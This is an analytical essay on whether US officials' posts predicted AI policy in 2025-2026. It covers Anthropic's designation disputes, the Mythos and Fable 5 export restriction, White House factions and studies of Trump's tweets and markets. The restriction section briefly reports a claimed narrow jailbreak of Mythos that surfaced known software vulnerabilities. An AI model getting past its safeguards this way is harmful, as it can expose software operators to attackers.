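
| Date | Official | Office held | What he wrote | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Sacks | AI czar | Accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering | No known measure against Anthropic |
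| Early November 2025 | Sacks | AI czar | Blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | No known measure against safety groups |
| 18 November 2025 | Trump (Truth Social) | President | Called for "one Federal Standard" | Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, but Congress passed no standard |
| 8 December 2025 | Sacks | AI czar | Promised that preemption would spare state child-safety laws | The order exempted them from the planned federal statute, but not from federal lawsuits |
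| 26 February 2026 | Michael | Under secretary of war | Called Amodei "a liar" with a "God-complex" | Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, using Michael's memo |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump (Truth Social) | President | Ordered agencies to drop Anthropic and threatened criminal consequences | Agencies began dropping it that day, a judge blocked the ban on 26 March, and no prosecution is known |
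| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth | Secretary of war | Ordered a designation and barred contractors from any business with Anthropic | He signed a much narrower designation on 3 March |
| Mid-August 2026 | Sacks | PCAST co-chair | Rejected any AI agency as "a DMV for AI" | Created no such agency |
| 3 September 2026 | Michael | Under secretary of war | Wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk | Kept one of two designations in force, which an appeals court upheld |
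| 14 September 2026 | Trump (Truth Social) | President | Called the danger of AI a hoax and rejected guardrails | Imposed no binding safety rules on developers, but set up a task force |

Four of these posts promised, demanded or ordered government action: Trump's in November, Sacks's in December, and Trump's and Hegseth's on 27 February. The government acted after all four, within hours to 23 days, but each time it did less than the official had led readers to expect. Trump asked for a national standard, but the order that followed directed agencies to fight state laws. Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, then signed a designation that did not affect most of that business.

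The Pentagon also softened Hegseth's six-month timetable for changing suppliers. By mid-March, it was offering senior leaders more time if they needed it, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Michael told CNBC that "obviously we're going to make exceptions" if a sensitive operation still depended on Claude.

Three posts, Sacks's in October and November and Michael's in February, attacked someone without promising any action. Only Michael's was soon followed by a measure against its target, and he was negotiating for the department that took that measure. Sacks's August post and the two September posts defended existing policy, which then stayed much the same. A forecaster would have expected this without reading the posts, because Congress had failed to pass an AI law for years.

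The record of four out of four exaggerates how well officials' posts predict policy. The two posts of 27 February concerned the same dispute, so they are closer to one case than two. Trump's post was also the order that the agencies obeyed, so it caused the policy rather than foretelling it.

Famous posts overrepresent threats that came true, because reporters return to those and forget the ones that came to nothing. Suppose officials make 200 threats and carry out 20. If people remember all 20 but only 10 of the empty threats, they will think two in three threats come true, when the real figure is one in ten. A fair test would require collecting every post in which these officials named an AI company or bill, recording any threats in them, and only then checking what happened.

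Officials' posts look less predictive when one starts from the government's actions and looks back for warnings. No well-known post warned of Hegseth's January memo requiring "any lawful use", Trump's decision in May to scrap an order on AI, or the June restriction on Anthropic's most capable models, which cut off more customers than anything in the table.

### The spring 2026 reversal

At the start of 2026, officials' public statements suggested that they firmly opposed government testing of new models. Trump had signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" three days after revoking Biden's order on safety tests. Kratsios had complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer. Anyone who took these statements as a forecast would have expected the government to stay out of decisions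 about which models companies could release.

Anthropic's Mythos model changed many officials' minds that spring. It was so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview, and the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the companies and the government, but Anthropic said it did. *The New York Times*, as quoted by Platformer, reported that officials were discussing a formal review of new models, possibly similar to one Britain was developing.

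Trump wrote in February that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, but his post was a poor guide to how agencies would treat Mythos, the company's best model. While one group of officials was removing Anthropic's products from the government, another was trying to give agencies more access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software.

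The officials who had mocked safety fears were probably sincere, and for a time their posts were a good guide to policy. But they based that policy on a belief about what AI could do, and a new model made the belief hard to keep. A post that dismisses a danger is therefore a weaker sign of future policy than it seems, because AI changes every few months. Not everyone who wanted safety rules welcomed the reversal. Platformer mentions critics who feared that the administration would use its power over releases to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

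The change was also less complete than it first appeared. Trump had planned an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily give the government an early look at their models. He scrapped it on 21 May after Sacks phoned him and passed on the industry's worry that it would be too burdensome, according to a Politico report summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

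Sacks had given up the post of AI czar two months earlier, but he still had more influence than his formal authority suggested. Although he could not sign or cancel an order himself, he could still call Trump, who had that power. His posts gave readers a fair idea of what he would say in such a call, but not of whether Trump would take his advice.

In June, Trump did issue an order on testing advanced models before release. It made testing voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks kept licensing out of the order, and it still calls him the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks had argued for months that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, and on this point his public statements predicted the order's contents well.

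### The restriction on Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, soon after Trump issued the voluntary order, Lutnick sent Amodei a letter imposing licence requirements on one company, Anthropic, for two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos for wider commercial release, with guardrails meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's full cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

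Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and cut off every customer's access to both models that night. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this was the only way to be sure of complying, because the order covered even its own foreign employees. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

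An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning bypass the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it had not. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This made some sense, because if a model can find weaknesses in government networks, even a short delay gives their operators time to fix them before attackers can use the model.

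Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

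If Anthropic's description was accurate, the restriction was out of proportion to the evidence. But the company was judging its own product, and the letter contained no technical details that outsiders could check. Anthropic wanted Congress to set out a clear and fair process for blocking models, and did not object to the government having that power. The administration had avoided creating such a process when it made its own testing order voluntary.

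A week later, Trump told Axios (2026) that he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security: "not now, but a week ago, maybe". He left the G7 summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". He also said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in, referring to Amazon, which had reported a vulnerability to the government. He still would not rule out using the Defense Production Act against the company.

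The administration lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the trade-measures database Global Trade Alert. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns. Customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

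Trump's interview and an unnamed official's remark about "the next few weeks" were the best forecasts of how this dispute would end. Both concerned a decision the government was already making. Years of posts against regulation by Sacks and his allies would have misled a reader about what happened in June, because those posts opposed new laws, while Lutnick was using powers the government already had.

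The 18-day restriction was part of the reason Britain began to study how losing access to American models would harm it, according to a *Financial Times* report that Fortune summarised. A promise on X not to repeat the restriction would probably not have reassured British officials much.

### Lutnick and Michael on whether Anthropic was forgiven

On Tuesday 1 September, an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported the remarks the next day and called them a remarkable turnaround. The same day, Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that the company had "gotten religion" and appeared on stage with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina.

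Brown had done much to repair the relationship, holding several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On stage he praised a post in which Trump had called data centres a source of prosperity. Companies can fear officials' posts, but they can also easily show goodwill by publicly agreeing with one.

On Thursday Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk at @DeptofWar". He added "Thank you for your attention to this matter!", a phrase Trump often uses in his posts. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) noted that he did not mention the lawsuits. His statement was accurate but incomplete, because one of the department's two designations remained in force. A judge had overturned the other a week earlier.

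The two men seemed to contradict each other because Lutnick said "we" as if he were speaking for the whole administration. He had settled a dispute over export controls, which his own department had imposed and lifted. The Pentagon's dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Lutnick had no power to settle it. A bank deciding whether to use Claude had little reason to worry about Michael's post, but a missile manufacturer would have made a serious mistake by relying on Lutnick's interview.

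Each statement was a good guide to what the speaker's own department did next. The Pentagon defended its remaining designation in court and won later that month, and the Commerce Department is not known to have restored the controls by early December. Lutnick's offer of trust was easier to withdraw, however, because it expressed how he felt about a company, whereas Michael was describing a formal measure that Hegseth would have to revoke.

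### The split in the White House

Officials had been divided over AI since at least the spring. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which draws on the same Politico report as TechCentral.ie, describes three camps. Sacks wanted as few rules as possible so that American companies could compete with China. Hegseth wanted tighter barriers around models such as Mythos because he feared China would get the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted little regulation but thought companies should volunteer their models for early checks.

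Sacks and Hegseth both worried about China but drew opposite conclusions, so a post about beating China is weak evidence of whether its author wants fewer controls or more.

The balance between the camps also changed. On 18 June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks was stepping back from daily work and influence was passing to a wider group. Lutnick came first on its list of the people running AI policy "for now". In September, *The Atlantic* described Wiles and Bessent as open to regulation and Lutnick as wanting Washington to keep out of the way, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Yet Lutnick had signed the strictest control on an AI model that year, so his general opinion of regulation poorly predicted how he would respond to an urgent security warning from officials.

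When officials disagree this much, a post by one of them mostly shows what that official's camp wants. The post is much more informative if someone from a rival camp says the same thing. For example, if Bessent or Wiles had joined Trump in calling the danger a hoax that September, readers would have had better reason to think the argument inside the White House was over.

### The report on Sacks's finances

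On 16 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on officials' research into whether Sacks could profit from blocking AI regulation. According to Kaloi's summary of the report, he had become a particular source of friction for some officials since leaving the post of czar. Other officials had grown worried about how far the technology had advanced and how little the administration had done at first to examine it.

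Kaloi quotes no reply from Sacks about his finances. Her article includes remarks he made to CBS News the day before the report came out, in response to people who thought AI threatened humanity. He said that political actors had an incentive to "amplify the fear" during an election season, and that AI companies must make their products safe or "step aside for people who can do that". He defended his policy but did not address whether he stood to gain from it.

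Even if Sacks wanted to block rules to benefit his investments, his posts would predict policy just as well as long as Trump kept taking his advice. Forecasters could learn more from the news that some of his colleagues distrusted him enough to look into his affairs. Without their support, he depended heavily on his access to Trump. Two days before the report, Trump had telephoned the summit held by Sacks's podcast, so that access still seemed good.

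### How markets reacted to Trump's tweets

During Trump's first term, economists studied whether his tweets moved financial markets. Investors lose money when they misread a policy signal, so they have a strong reason to interpret each tweet correctly, and prices reflect their interpretations. These studies also use far larger samples than ten famous posts.

The most precise study is about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019), Bianchi, Kind and Kung collected tweets in which Trump pressed the Fed to lower interest rates, excluding those that coincided with other important economic news. They then examined futures contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate traders expect the Fed to set. They compared the last trade a few seconds before each tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it.

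On average, a tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points, or 0.0026 percentage points. The Fed usually changes rates by 25 basis points at a time. If traders expected either no change or a cut of that size, each tweet raised the chance they gave to a cut by about 1 percentage point. Over a full day, the average effect was 2.15 basis points, which would raise that chance by 8.6 percentage points. The daily figure is less certain because other news can also affect expectations over 24 hours.

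Several checks support the researchers' conclusion. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting hardly moved, as expected if traders were reacting to possible Fed decisions. Randomly chosen tweets on other subjects had no consistent effect. When Trump criticised the Fed outside Twitter, expected rates also fell, so his pressure mattered more than the platform.

Bianchi and colleagues also found evidence that the Fed later changed policy in the direction Trump wanted. This is harder to establish than a price movement within five minutes, since the Fed had other reasons to cut rates in 2019. Theirs is the only one of these studies to test whether policy followed the president's words. The study also complicates the idea that a signal needs authority behind it, because Trump could not order the Fed to cut rates, but traders evidently thought he might get his way by pressing hard enough.

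Tweets about individual companies had shorter-lived effects. Ge and colleagues examined 34 events between November 2016 and July 2017 and compared each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. In January 2017, for instance, Trump threatened Toyota with a "big border tax" if it built a factory in Mexico, and Toyota's American shares quickly fell by more than a dollar from about $121.

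Before Trump's inauguration, such tweets moved prices by about 1.14 per cent on the day, but the movement seemed to reverse over the next few days. The effect was weaker after he took office, even though he then had far more power to carry out a threat. Investors may have learned by then that he often didn't follow through. *Do Investors Care About Presidential Company‐Specific Tweets?* (2019), a longer version of the study, reports only "some evidence" for the reversal.

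Brans and Scholtens (2020), in *Under his thumb*, studied 100 tweets from Trump's first two years after the election and found no significant effect on share prices overall. Hostile tweets were followed by an abnormal fall of 0.37 per cent on the day and another 0.71 per cent the next day, while supportive tweets had no clear effect. The study covers only those two days, so it can't show whether the losses lasted.

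Machus, Mestel and Theissen (2021) followed prices for longer in *Heroes, just for one day*, which covers 99 events involving 39 companies and uses minute-by-minute prices for 29 of the tweets. Share prices moved within the first minutes and then returned to where they would otherwise have been. Trading and news coverage had usually picked up before Trump tweeted, which suggests he was often commenting on a story investors already knew. Investors who learn nothing new about a company's future from a tweet have no reason to keep its share price lower.

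The studies of Trump's tweets about companies apply better to Sacks's attacks on Anthropic than to the February ban. In most of those tweets Trump praised or scolded a business, and in some he threatened it with a tax or a lost contract, but he rarely ordered the whole government to stop buying from it. The February posts gave contractors and agencies something new to act on, so their effect should have been larger and lasted longer. Anthropic reported losing deals, which is consistent with this, although those losses show how customers reacted rather than investors.

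The Fed study is a better comparison for Trump's demands that Congress override state AI laws, since in both cases he was pressing a body he could not command. It suggests forecasters should raise the odds slightly after each such post and somewhat more if the pressure continues. But a post about preemption should probably count for less than one about interest rates, because the Fed can change rates with one committee vote, while a federal AI law needs majorities in two chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

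None of these economists studied advisers or cabinet secretaries, so applying their figures to Sacks, Michael or Hegseth is mostly guesswork. But Fortune reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and even a 0.37 per cent fall from that level would be about $3.6 billion.

Until 19 November Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so economists could not use its share price to measure how investors reacted to the February ban or the June restriction. They can now study posts about the company this way, beginning with Sacks's attack on Amodei's proposals on 30 November. They will need many posts, because a newly listed company's shares can easily move several per cent in a day for unrelated reasons.
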